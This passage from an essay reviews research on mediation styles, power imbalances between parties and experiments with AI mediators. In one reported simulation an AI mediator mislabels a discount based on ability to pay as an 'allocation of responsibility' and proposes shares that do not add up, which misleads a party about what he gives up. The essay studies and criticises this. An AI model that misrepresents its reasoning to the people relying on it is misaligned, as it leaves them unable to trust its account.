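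The Postal Service's experience suggests that people don't need a verdict to feel that a process was just. But employees' opinions of a transformative mediator don't show how they would have rated one who told them how strong their complaint was. Comparing the programme with the Ohio courts would not help much, because postal workers often had to keep working with the person they had complained about, while two drivers who collided in Ohio would probably never meet again.

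### What people say they want

The American Bar Association survey that Lande cites also covered people who use mediators, and they were much keener on evaluation than the mediators were. Thorpe reports in *Final Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* that 95% of users thought it would help in at least half of their cases if the mediator analysed the strengths and weaknesses. 60% thought the same of predicting the court's decision, and 84% of recommending a specific settlement, more than double the share among mediators. 74% of users wanted some pressure to accept a specific solution.

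Nearly all of these users were lawyers, though, and 82% of survey respondents had attended more than 30 mediations. The task force also telephoned 13 people who had been parties themselves, and they disagreed with the lawyers. Eight of the 11 who answered the question objected to a mediator telling them what to do, as in "You should accept this offer." Half objected even to "I think this is the best offer you're going to get."

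Thirteen interviews are too few to measure how common this view is, but the Ohio study found the same difference among thousands of people. A recommendation made the process seem less fair to parties but did not change how fair it seemed to lawyers. The task force suggests that parties are more protective of the decision because it belongs to them. Lawyers may also want a mediator's opinion for reasons their clients do not share. Mediators told the task force that some lawyers privately asked them to lower a client's expectations, then argued forcefully for those expectations in front of the client.

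Even among the lawyers, nearly half said that it was sometimes wrong for a mediator to assess the strengths and weaknesses of a case, and nearly half said the same about recommending a settlement. Most said that it was important for a mediator to exert some pressure, yet they gave similar support to refraining from pressure. The task force attributes this to some people thinking of pressure to keep talking rather than pressure to accept a particular offer.

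The contractor and the homeowner have more in common with the people Irvine interviewed. Irvine (2018), in *Evaluation or guidance?*, describes early conversations with people who had been through small-claims mediation in Scotland, mostly without a lawyer. They said the mediators had given them no information about the law, and they assumed neutral people were not supposed to. Most said yes when asked whether they would have liked some "guidance" on it. One said they would have accepted it if the mediators had called the claim a lot of nonsense, and would have stopped holding out for something they weren't due.

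Irvine gives no numbers, and people seldom turn down guidance when they give up nothing by accepting it. The parties' explanations for the mediators' silence are more revealing. Some thought the mediators had firm opinions but were too professional to voice them. Others concluded that mediation had nothing to do with the law and was about morality, persuasion or who had the stronger personality. A mediator who stays neutral by not discussing the law may therefore lead an inexperienced party to think the law doesn't matter, and that party may then give in to someone more forceful.

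Irvine distinguishes guidance from evaluation, using "evaluation" to mean a prediction. A mediator gives guidance by telling a claimant that they must prove their case and that a judge will usually want an expert's view on the state of a kitchen. This is general legal information on the scale set out earlier, so the interviews support a fairly modest step. The claimant who would have accepted "nonsense" wanted much more, and was ready to give up a claim on a mediator's word, which is what worries Love.

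### When the opinion comes from an AI

The people in these studies were judging human mediators, many of whom were lawyers. An AI can easily give the parties a voice. Most of the Ohio sessions lasted between half an hour and three hours, which the two sides and their lawyers had to share. In a thread with the AI, the homeowner can describe every door and the contractor can reply at any hour.

It is harder to say whether the parties would feel heard. An AI can restate both accounts accurately within seconds, but someone who thinks of it as a text generator may not believe it has considered anything. A specific opinion might help, for the same reason it may have helped in Ohio. Both parties can check a statement like "The photographs show two doors out of line, and the delivery note supports the contractor's date" against what they sent. If the AI miscounts the doors, they will know it has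 not read their evidence properly and have good reason to distrust the rest.

Researchers could test how believing that the mediator is an AI affects parties' sense of fairness by giving everyone the same mediation and telling half of them that a human wrote the mediator's messages. Within each half, they would vary whether the mediator asked for both accounts before giving an opinion, and whether it gave reasons. If people rate an AI as less fair mainly because they assume it doesn't listen, asking for both accounts should raise its ratings more than the supposed human's and narrow the gap between them. If they object to a machine judging people at all, much of the gap would remain even when the mediator asked for both accounts and gave reasons. The researchers would need to include people whom the opinion went against, since they are the most likely to look for a reason to reject it.

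### Feeling fairly treated

High ratings would not show that the AI had been fair. Stark's tenant might have rated her student mediators highly if she had settled for $250 without hearing about double damages.

Several scholars have objected that parties may be content only because they expect little or do not know what they are entitled to. Wissler replies that, if so, the people who know least should give the highest ratings. But in Ohio, lawyers found the process fairer than parties did, and representatives of businesses found it fairer than people who were in court for themselves.

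This is reasonable evidence that ignorance does not explain all of the good ratings. But lawyers and businesses may have been happier for other reasons, such as being used to mediation or getting good results from it. And even if knowledge generally raises people's ratings, some people will still be pleased with a process that was unfair to them, and an average rating cannot identify them.

Thibaut and Walker's discovery makes the problem worse, because a process that seems fair can lead people to accept bad results that they would otherwise resist. A human mediator needs patience to hear out two angry people for three hours, but an AI can easily thank both parties for their honesty, summarise their feelings and assure them that their views matter, whatever it is about to recommend. People in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at spotting false claims, so the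 parties may not notice when a considerate AI is wrong.

An error that affects one kind of party is especially hard for those parties to notice. If the AI underrated every contractor's chance of winning, each contractor could still truthfully report that it had heard them out, treated them with respect and explained its reasoning. They would discover the error only by comparing their settlements with those of many other contractors, which none of them is in a position to do.

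## When one party is weaker than the other

The contractor and the homeowner have so far bargained roughly as equals. Suppose instead that the contractor has fitted kitchens for 20 years, has been through a dozen disputes over unpaid bills and can show every offer to a lawyer. The homeowner has never been in a dispute like this, knows nothing about consumer law and writes in a second language. An AI that gives them equal time and offers no opinions treats them alike, but the contractor will probably get the better deal.

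### Kinds of imbalance

Money mostly affects how long a party can wait. The business can't always wait longer, since the contractor may have wages to pay on Friday while the homeowner loses nothing by keeping the $10,000 for another month. Legal knowledge affects what a party thinks to ask for. Fluency affects how much of a party's case the mediator takes in. Someone who writes "door no good, he not come" may have a stronger complaint than someone who sends a numbered list of dates.

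A party is dependent when they need something from the other after the dispute is over. A tenant may want her lease renewed, and an employee may want to keep the job. They may know exactly what they are owed and still not dare to ask for it. A party who is afraid expects to be punished for speaking, perhaps that same evening, by someone they live with.

An opinion on who is right can't fix every kind of weakness. If the homeowner has never heard of a rule, the AI can state it. If the contractor needs cash by Friday, hearing that they would probably win in four months is little help. And if a woman is afraid of her husband, telling them both that a court would give her the house may put her in more danger.

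### A remedy the homeowner has never heard of

The best argument against a mediator who never evaluates is that the weaker party may sign away a legal right without knowing it exists. The mediator's silence then helps the party who does know.

Suppose both parties expect a court to award the contractor $7,000, which is the bill less $3,000 for the defects, and a hearing would again cost each of them $1,500. Suppose also that a consumer law lets customers deduct twice the cost of repairs if the contractor ignored a written complaint, as this contractor did. A court would then award only $4,000, but the homeowner would have to ask for the double deduction. The contractor has heard about this law from a lawyer, but nobody has mentioned it to the homeowner.

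| | Expected award | Least the contractor accepts | Most the homeowner pays | Middle of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The homeowner doesn't know the law | $7,000 | $5,500 | $8,500 | $7,000 |
| Both know the law | $4,000 | $2,500 | $5,500 | $4,000 |

The contractor stands to gain about $3,000 from the homeowner not knowing about the deduction. If they settle at $7,000, the homeowner pays $1,500 more than they would have paid by claiming the deduction in court, even after the cost of the hearing. The homeowner probably wouldn't realize this and would be grateful for the AI's help.

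Reality testing would not prevent this. The AI can ask the homeowner what they would have to prove about the doors, but people can't test a claim they have never thought of making. Having the homeowner list the weak points of their own case, as Babcock and colleagues had students do, could even make matters worse, because the homeowner would lose confidence without learning the strongest point in their favour.

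In a dispute between a homeowner and a contractor over the state of some doors, the AI could tell both parties, "Where you live, a customer can sometimes deduct more than the cost of repairs if a contractor ignored a written complaint. You may both want to check whether that applies here." The AI can give this general legal information without judging the state of the doors, whether the homeowner's message counts as a complaint, or what a court would do. The contractor can still argue that the homeowner sent the message to the wrong address.

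The contractor might fairly object that one sentence from a supposedly neutral AI has just cost them $3,000. But the AI would do the same for the contractor. In many places, a builder who hasn't been paid can register a claim against the house, and the AI should mention this if the contractor doesn't know it. Applying the same rule to both parties can still help one much more than the other, but a mediator who stays silent to avoid this has to accept the $7,000 settlement, which favours the contractor.

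### Uninformed, unlawful and unwise terms

The AI should question a term when the law doesn't allow it or when a party doesn't understand what they are giving up. If the homeowner agrees to $7,000 without knowing about the deduction, the AI should tell them about it before writing up the settlement. If the homeowner then says, "I know, but I want this finished," the AI has no reason to object. People are free to give up money to end a dispute, and an AI that refused to write down a bad bargain would be deciding the case itself.

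Unlawful terms are different because the parties can't make them lawful by agreeing to them. The contractor might offer a discount if the homeowner agrees to skip a compulsory inspection of the wiring. Both might be happy with that, but the next family to live in the house would have no say. In a divorce, parents may try to bargain away support that the law treats as belonging to the child. The AI should say that the term may be unlawful and leave it out of any draft until someone qualified has checked it.

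This duty requires a legal judgment, so an AI that isn't allowed to make one can't perform it. But the AI can judge the agreement without deciding who behaved well or who would win in court. The Family Mediation Council's code in England and Wales allows its members to take a similar step if the parties consent.

### When an opinion makes things worse

The mediator's opinion may not help the weaker party, although the argument so far assumes it would. The contractor sends the AI dated invoices, captioned photographs and a clear account of the delay, while the homeowner sends four lines. If the AI forecasts an award from these submissions, the contractor will get a more favorable forecast because of better writing. The homeowner, who knows hardly anything about the law, is also less able to challenge the result.

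The AI can reduce the problem by asking more questions about the thinner account before it forms a view, such as how far out of line the doors are, when the homeowner first told the contractor, and whether the homeowner has the message. These questions give the homeowner extra help, which the contractor can see in a shared thread. They are easier to justify than an extra argument for the homeowner, because the answers may favour the contractor. The AI can also let each party write in the language they know best.

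Asking more questions does less to correct prejudice. In *Fairness and Formality*, Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) concluded from social science research that alternatives to court probably increase the risk of prejudice, especially against people with little power. They reasoned that prejudiced people act on their prejudice more in some settings than in others. A courtroom's rules of procedure and open commitment to fairness discourage this, and a private conversation with a mediator has much less of either.

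*The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) describes a 1972 experiment that gives this some support. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind gave male law students a test case, a list of factors they could lawfully consider and a list of factors they could not. Even students who admitted to a bias gave the unlawful factors less weight. If that holds for mediators, an evaluation tied to a stated rule, such as "The contract gives 1 May as an estimate," leaves less room for prejudice than a general impression, such as "I found the contractor more credible." But law students following instructions in an experiment may behave differently from tired mediators, and a mediator can also choose which rule to mention.

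In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), law professor Trina Grillo argued that compulsory mediation in divorce and custody cases could harm women, partly because mediators discouraged anger, blame and talk about the past. A mother who says "I raised these children and he was never there" is basing her claim entirely on the past. If the mediator asks her to look to the future, both parents start from the same position, and she loses her argument without anyone answering it. An AI would do the same to the homeowner by writing, "Let's not dwell on the cabinets. What would you like to happen now?"

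Grillo's argument challenges the idea that avoiding blame is neutral. A rule against discussing fault doesn't hurt a person who did nothing wrong and has no complaint, but it greatly helps the person who is at fault. Grillo did not conclude that mediators should decide who is right, however. She distrusted the power they already had, particularly over people whom a court had ordered to attend.

### Small claims in Albuquerque

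LaFree and Rack tested some of these fears in the small claims court of Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. They compared 312 cases that a judge decided with 154 that settled for money in mediation. No case involved more than $5,000. For each case, they divided the amount the claimant was to receive by the amount claimed. They use "Anglo" for white people who are not Hispanic, and most of those they counted as minorities were Hispanic.

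| Claimants | Average share of the claim received in court | Average share received in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 74% | 71% |
| Anglo women | 60% | 69% |
| Minority men | 55% | 40% |
| Minority women | 65% | 46% |

Much of this gap has to do with the kinds of cases people brought. LaFree and Rack borrow the legal scholar Marc Galanter's distinction between "repeat players", such as debt collectors and landlords, who are often in court, and "one-shot players", who may go once in their lives. Anglo men were more often repeat players, and repeat players did better. After accounting for this and other features of the case, such as its size and whether each side had a lawyer, LaFree and Rack found no significant differences in court outcomes by ethnicity or gender.

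In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less of their claim than Anglo men in similar cases, or about $260 on a claim of average size. Minority women received about 15 points less, though that gap could be due to chance. Anglo women did well in mediation, and when someone claimed money from them, they tended to pay less than Anglo men, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Grillo's argument. LaFree and Rack caution that divorce might be different.

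Mediation seems to have made ethnicity matter more but reduced the advantage of having a lawyer. In court, a claimant with a lawyer received 28 percentage points more of the claim than a similar claimant without one. In mediation the advantage was four points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI designer who thinks of "the weaker party" as a single kind of person would miss this difference. The result for lawyers is somewhat uncertain, though, because claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse mediation, and those who agreed to it may have been the more accommodating ones.

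The mediators were volunteers who worked in pairs, and their ethnicity mattered. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 72% of their claims on average and minority claimants 37%. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 76% and 41%. With two minority mediators, they were 61% and 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, so this finding needs checking elsewhere before anyone relies on it. In the six cases where two women mediated a minority woman's claim, she received 6% of it on average, but that sample is even smaller.

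These mediators had at least 40 hours of training, where they learned to focus on the process and give no opinions on settlements or on what a court might do. LaFree and Rack's interviews suggest that some had opinions anyway. In one case, a Hispanic man was suing his Anglo neighbours for vandalism. He had witnesses, and the neighbours had already admitted most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

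LaFree and Rack think three things together produced the lower settlements for minority claimants. The people being sued conceded less to them. Anglo mediators tended to treat an Anglo claimant's demand for money as fixed and a minority claimant's as negotiable. Minority claimants also more often had aims other than money. They accepted a non-monetary settlement in 26% of cases, compared with 13% for Anglo claimants, and dropped their claims nearly three times as often.

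The last explanation makes it hard to say how much of the gap was unfair. A Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sued an Anglo businessman over a damaged silver belt buckle and settled without getting the money. She told the researchers that she wasn't happy with the result but hadn't felt comfortable confronting him. She also reported being "very satisfied". She may have cared more about ending the quarrel than about the money, or she may have given way because confronting him was harder than accepting the loss. Probably both were true, and neither a mediator nor a researcher with a questionnaire could easily separate the two motives.

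The results count against the idea that withholding opinions protects people with less power, but they can't show that giving opinions would have protected them, because no mediators in Albuquerque were allowed to give any. The nearest comparison LaFree and Rack mention is Neil Vidmar's research on settlement hearings of 10 to 30 minutes, in which the third party told people what a court would probably decide. Vidmar concluded that consumers and tenants did as well there as at trial, after accounting for how much the other side had admitted owing from the start. This is mildly encouraging for evaluation, but Vidmar did not compare ethnic groups. When LaFree and Rack measured outcomes Vidmar's way in their own cases, minority women in mediation still came out significantly worse off.

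LaFree and Rack conclude that mediators of any style should give up their power to bring people to an agreement when the negotiation is badly unbalanced. A company that rewards its AI for settlements would be training it to seek agreement even in those cases.

### Complaints against employers

In a workplace discrimination complaint, the employer has more money and usually a lawyer, and the employee may still depend on the employer for a job or a reference. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) offers mediation for these complaints. According to the EEOC's *Studies of the Mediation Program*, its mediators test how realistic each side's position is and ask the parties to imagine themselves in each other's place, but they give no opinion on the complaint.

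Employees were nearly as satisfied with EEOC mediation as employers were. McDermott, Obar and colleagues (2000) surveyed participants for *An Evaluation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Mediation Program*. They found that 79% of employees and 87% of employers were satisfied with the fairness of the session, and that 91% of employees and 96% of employers would use the programme again. Employers were more satisfied with the fairness, as one would expect if they had the upper hand, but the eight-point difference is small. And as Stark's tenant illustrates, satisfaction can't show whether the employees got what their complaints were worth.

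Money is a better guide to that. A further study of the programme by McDermott and Obar in 2004 compared mediators' styles and found that employees received more on average when the mediator had been evaluative, though both employees and employers were somewhat more satisfied when the mediator had been facilitative. If a mediator's assessment gets employees more money but leaves them slightly less satisfied, most would probably still prefer to have it.

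This evidence is limited. The study covers only cases that settled, so it omits any in which the employer walked out after hearing an unwelcome assessment and the employee was left with nothing. The differences in satisfaction were small, and McDermott and Obar did not test whether chance could explain them. Mediators may also have evaluated more often when the complaint was strong or the sums were large, which would raise the average settlement even if their opinions had no effect. Strong complaints also attract lawyers more easily, so employees with lawyers might have received more whatever the mediator did.

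The word "evaluative" is ambiguous here as well. The EEOC calls reality testing an evaluative technique, but a facilitative mediator would also use it. An evaluative session in this programme may have consisted of hard questions to the employer about its records, without any prediction of what a jury would do. The higher settlements therefore don't show that employees gain from a merits evaluation. The study is best read as a sign that testing both sides' cases need not hurt the weaker party.

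The EEOC has also tried to help without judging the complaint. It has trained its mediators in "leveling the playing field" and looked for lawyers who will represent people for free. An AI could similarly point the homeowner to a free advice service before the two sides exchange offers. This would only help if such a service exists and can answer in time.

### Fear and domestic abuse

When one party has abused the other, the two may not belong in mediation at all, whether or not the mediator evaluates who is right. In *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, Krieger (2002) argues that compulsory mediation makes domestic violence a private matter again, after campaigners spent decades making it a public one. Krieger also argues that it makes abusers less accountable, does not address the imbalance of power and may harm the victim again. StopVAW, a website about violence against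 women, adds that courts often don't review mediated agreements properly and that mediators may not have the training to recognise abuse.

Others think that a ban harms the people it is meant to protect. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) describes a victim who asked about mediation and was told, "We don't mediate domestic violence cases." Another victim said ten years later that being cross-examined in her divorce was still the worst experience of her life. The article concludes that mediation can work for victims, but only if mediators screen every case for violence, watch for imbalances of power and put the parties in separate rooms when necessary. It condenses a *Yale Journal of Law and Feminism* article that Graham (2010), in *Law Review Article*, attributes to Mary Adkins, then a student director of Yale's domestic violence clinic.

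The two sides disagree partly because they compare mediation with different kinds of court. Krieger compares it with a court that holds the abuser to account, and Adkins with one in which the abuser's lawyer questions the victim for an hour. Both kinds of court exist. Krieger's objection is also much stronger when a judge has ordered the victim to attend than when the victim wants to mediate and can refuse.

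In a randomised trial published in 2021, Amy Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues assigned separating parents in Washington, DC, who had reported worrying levels of violence, to ordinary litigation, mediation in separate rooms or mediation by video. They concluded that mediation may be a suitable alternative to court for such parents if both are willing, the staff are well trained and the setting is secure. This supports Adkins, but only conditionally, because the parents had been carefully screened and the mediation took place under a court's protection. A chatbot used on a phone at home provides neither safeguard.

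Keeping people apart has drawbacks in ordinary disputes. In the 47 studies that Wissler reviewed, caucusing either made no difference to the parties' views and later conflict or made them worse, and outside labour disputes it did not lead to more settlements. When people are afraid of each other, these drawbacks are probably worth accepting. But separating the contractor and the homeowner as a precaution would prevent each from seeing and correcting what the other has said.

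### What an AI can tell from text

A human mediator can notice that one party looks at the other before answering, but an AI that sees only text can't. It may see that one party has conceded every point within ten minutes, that someone's answers have become much shorter since the other person joined, or that a party writes "whatever he wants is fine". Frightened people write like this, but so do people who are bored, busy or generous. The jewellery owner in Albuquerque might have written the same words out of fear or for one of these other reasons.

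Other imbalances are easier to detect. An AI can see that one party cites clauses and the other doesn't mention the law, or that only one signs messages with a company name and a lawyer's address. It shouldn't guess at a party's weakness from their name or grammar, because it would then treat people according to the same traits that seem to have influenced the mediators in Albuquerque. It can ask both parties whether they have had advice, need the money by a certain date, or will have to deal with each other afterwards.

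The AI also can't tell who is typing or watching. An abusive husband might answer for his wife, or stand behind her while she answers. Participants in the EEOC's online mediations named a "safe space" as one reason for liking them. An employee at home is out of the employer's reach, but a wife at home may be sitting next to the person she fears. A private channel doesn't protect her if he knows her password, and even the question "Are you afraid of him?" could do harm if he sees it.

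One precaution is for the AI to ask each person the same questions separately before any shared conversation begins. If both know that it asks all its users these questions, neither can infer that the other has made an accusation. Some victims will still say that everything is fine, so a reassuring answer is some evidence, but not enough to treat a couple as safe. When the people in a dispute live together, there is a good case for referring any doubtful situation to a trained person.

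The AI can stop a mediation without deciding whether one party hit the other. It needs only a reasonable suspicion that one of them can't speak freely. The standard can be low because the parties keep their legal rights even if the mediator stops by mistake. They can still negotiate, find a human mediator or go to court. But stopping has drawbacks, as Adkins's example of the cross-examined wife shows, so the AI should tell the parties where else they can go.

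The AI also has to be careful how it ends a session. If it writes in the shared thread, "I am ending this because I'm concerned about coercion," it accuses one person in front of the other, and may reveal to a violent man that his wife has spoken about him. It reveals less by writing, "I'm not the right way to handle this dispute, and here are two services that may be able to help." Because that message deliberately leaves out the reason, an AI that is otherwise open with both parties should tell them at the start that it may end a session without giving one.

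The AI can also suggest independent advice without judging who is right, as long as it does so for both parties. If it advises only the homeowner to see a lawyer, the contractor will reasonably suspect that it has noticed something in the homeowner's favor. It can tell both of them, "Before you sign, each of you should check whether the law gives you any rights that these terms would end." That is less useful to the homeowner than naming the law on ignored complaints. If the AI knows of that law and has good reason to think it may apply, general advice isn't enough, especially when the homeowner is about to sign and the next free appointment is three weeks away.

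## How AI mediators behave in experiments

Hale and Gratch (2026) ran the most direct test of an AI mediator so far, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund and says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. The two must agree on the refund, the reviews and whether anyone apologises.

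An AI, GPT-4o, played every buyer, which the sellers learned only afterwards. Hale and Gratch used an AI to produce disputes that needed a mediator, because these talks usually fail when a seller responds to anger with anger, and many human buyers never get angry. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were 50 untrained people from the same recruitment website. The AI mediator combined two models. After each message, the smaller model rated from one to ten how much the talks needed a mediator, and if the score was above seven, the larger model wrote something.

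| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Mediator's messages per dispute | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% | 7.1 | 38% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% | 6.2 | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – | – |

Disputes mediated by the AI failed least often, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Hale and Gratch would have needed more than 300 disputes in each group to reliably detect a gap as large as the one between the AI and the human mediators. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an AI mediator helps people settle.

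The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the emotions in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Average negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after, but it did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. Because angry people may cool down anyway, Hale and Gratch also had the AI mediator mark where it would have stepped into the disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points either.

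This result is weaker than it looks, because the measure adds together anger, fear and sadness. When 255 people rated a sample of the same messages, their anger scores correlated moderately with the model's (0.58), but their fear scores hardly did (0.03). Fear contributed about as much to the result as anger did, and neither was statistically significant by itself.

Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains, the deal's total value to both sides. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most. The AI buyer always gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. A seller might give 50 points to having that review removed and only 20 to avoiding a refund. Trading a full refund for the review's removal would then gain the two sides 107 points together, compared with 34 if the seller kept the money and the review stayed up.

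The AI mediator did better relative to the human mediators when the two sides' priorities differed more, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for the sellers' own points but not for the buyers'. Failed talks scored zero, so some of the difference may come from how often people settled rather than how good their deals were. The analysis left out disputes with no mediator, so it can't show whether the AI was better than no mediator.

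### What the AI mediator evaluated

The AI proposed specific trade-offs. In one message, it asked whether the parties would accept a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both of them updating their reviews. A human mediator told the parties that they "will have to make some compromises", without proposing any they could accept.

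Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points, which a mediator normally has to learn in caucus, if the parties reveal it at all. Their instructions also asked them to help the parties find deals that were good for both. They therefore had good reason to propose trades, and the human mediators also earned a larger bonus when the parties achieved more of the possible joint gain. The human mediators may have proposed so few trades because they had no training, or because working out a package and typing it takes effort.

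Hale and Gratch suggest that language models "may natively fit more into the camp of evaluative mediation", by which they mean that the AI suggests solutions instead of only helping people communicate. On the scale set out earlier, this is suggesting options, which is far from saying who is right. The central question in the jersey dispute is a factual one about what the listing promised. None of the types of remark that Hale and Gratch report counting includes answering that question or predicting what a court would do. The AI did ask the parties to back up their claims more often than the human mediators did, which is close to reality testing.

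"Natively" is also too strong, because Hale and Gratch tested one set of instructions with one pair of models that could see both sides' priorities. An AI that had to discover what the parties wanted might ask many more questions and make far fewer proposals.

Another part of the instructions did require a judgment, though. One of the five reasons they listed for stepping in was that a party was making "unreasonable demands" that the other "can't possibly meet". Almost any seller can afford to refund a jersey, so although the second phrase seems to be about feasibility, a mediator who calls the demand for a refund unreasonable has to take some view of what the buyer deserves. The AI could take that view and write a soothing message because of it without ever telling the parties that it considered one of them unreasonable. A developer who wants a facilitative mediator could instead tell it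 to step in when a party asks for something that the other has said they cannot do.

### Earlier tests on written disputes

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could write one sensible message as a mediator. The researchers invented 50 disputes of four messages each, about matters such as noisy dogs and missing parcels. Members of the team wrote what a mediator might say next, and so did GPT-4o. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated the model's message better in 60% of cases and at least as good in 84%. They also compared the type of intervention each had chosen, such as calming people down or encouraging them to share information, and preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19.

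The human writers, rather than the AI, gave verdicts. They often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down for it. In one dispute, B refused to delete a picture of A from social media and made fun of A for asking. The human writer told B to delete it, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred this.

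That preference reflects how outsiders think a mediator should sound. None of the writers or evaluators had mediation experience, and no real A or B read the messages. Someone who wanted the picture gone, and might have had a legal right to its removal, could well have preferred the blunt version. The model's suggestion makes that possible right another point to negotiate.

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) used records of 1,782 two-person disputes over a jersey. GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that later failed to settle and 3.2 in those that settled. The researchers then showed 106 people an intervention by the model and one by an untrained human in the same dispute, and 71 preferred the model's. The disputes had all ended before anyone wrote these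 messages, so the study didn't test whether either message would have helped.

For their second study, Hale and colleagues ran 98 new disputes, each between two real people with an untrained human mediator. They worked out what GPT-4o would have done at each point and compared it with what the mediator did. Where the mediator acted more like the model, the parties got better results and felt better about them. This may be because the model's choices are good. It may also be because both the model and a sensible person would mostly stay silent in a calm dispute, which the parties would probably settle anyway.

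Models do worse on timing when the test has a correct answer, so a moment that seems reasonable to an onlooker may still be the wrong one. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested models on conflicts between people from different cultures, such as a quarrel between neighbours from Cyprus and Singapore over what makes a good neighbour. The models identified the turn at which the conflict arose less than 33% of the time, and they relied too much on where a message came in the conversation.

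### Systems that give verdicts

Li and colleagues' study of online flame wars comes closer to the question of who is right, because the "judgment" half of its task requires the model to identify unfair claims. They collected 737 hostile Reddit threads, on subjects from religion to football, and tested twelve models on them. For each thread, three models generated a list of what a good response should achieve, and human annotators corrected it. Another model then scored the responses against the list, and most of the tested models averaged about eight out of ten.

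Some of the models that helped write the lists were also tested. More importantly, a high score means that a judgment fitted the list, and nobody checked separately whether the judgment was right about who was to blame.

The Reddit users never saw the mediator's messages, so a model wrote the replies they might have made. These replies contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks but almost as much arguing. Li and colleagues describe inserting either the judgment or the calming message into the thread before generating them. Comparing the replies to each would have been a first, simulated test of whether announcing a verdict makes people angrier, but the published results don't separate the two.

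Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built the most openly evaluative system of the group. In it, language models play everyone involved in 330 real civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator receives each party's claim and the established facts, then must name the points in dispute, cite the relevant law and propose a solution. The parties bargain over the proposal for up to five rounds.

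The simulated parties decided whether to accept the result, and in the standard version all of them accepted it in 82% of cases. When Chen and colleagues told every party to compete, the rate fell to 11%. In disputes they rewrote to include misconduct such as deception, it was 36%. Models played the parties, so real people may behave differently.

A model also rated how satisfied the parties were and how likely they were to go to court. Chen and colleagues compared samples of these ratings with those of legal experts, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was good for the risk of a lawsuit (0.67) but poor for satisfaction (0.36), where the experts also barely agreed with one another.

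In one of the published transcripts, a villager called Jian was minding Zhang's sheep when they ate treated corn outside a shed belonging to a third man, Jiang. Thirty-four of the sheep died, and Zhang wanted 50,000 yuan. The AI mediator assigned 50% of the responsibility to Jian, 30% to Jiang and 20% to Zhang. It added that a court might put as much as 70% on Jian and that enforcing a judgment could take a year or two.

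After Jiang said he was poor, the mediator began to adjust the shares. In one proposal, Jian would pay 45%, Jiang 5,000 yuan and Zhang 15%. Since 5,000 yuan is a tenth of the loss, these shares add up to only 70%. Nobody in the simulation pointed this out, and Zhang went on bargaining as though 15% were his share. In the final proposal, Zhang's share was 40%, and Jiang's had fallen from 30% to 13%.

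The mediator had reduced Jiang's share because of what he could afford, not because of any new facts about the sheep or the corn, yet in its final proposal it still called the figures an "allocation of responsibility". A mediator can reasonably suggest that a poor man pay less, but it should not describe the discount as a finding about his fault, because Zhang might have argued harder if he had known he was giving up money he was owed.

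The simulated mediators also missed many relevant legal provisions. DeepSeek-V3, the standard model in the study, cited about 30% of the provisions that experts had listed for a case, and 36% when it could search a legal database. Newer models may do better, but a mediator that divides responsibility between the parties needs to know more of the relevant law than this.

How much a system evaluates depends largely on its design. Oshio (2025), in *Towards Human-Centered Legal AI*, describes a chatbot for family disputes that summarises and rephrases what people say and gives no legal advice. Scoring can also encourage more or less evaluation. *ProMediate* gives an AI mediator its highest mark for reasoning only if it finds and resolves the parties' logical errors without being asked, whereas the evaluators in *Robots in the Middle* preferred mediators who found less fault. Systems trained on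 these two standards would probably behave quite differently.

### Real people on both sides

Very few experiments have put an automated mediator between two real people. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019) reports one with 48 pairs of students in Haifa, each made up of a Hebrew speaker and an Arabic speaker. Each pair built an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from ready-made phrases, which each student saw in their own language. Each pair had either a trained human mediator or a program, assigned at random, and the students did not know which.

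The program followed simple rules. If the story stayed bland, it asked both students to choose phrases that expressed their own views. Once they had confronted each other, it asked for ideas that might resolve the conflict. If one student was doing more than two thirds of the work, it encouraged the other. It could only send open questions that specialists had written in advance, so it could not tell the students who was right.

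Zancanaro and colleagues found that an automated mediator did about as well as trained human mediators. A sample of 48 pairs could hide a moderate difference, and the pairs were writing a story together, not settling a dispute such as an unpaid bill. Still, the program mediated on a very bitter subject without taking sides and without the fluency of a modern language model.

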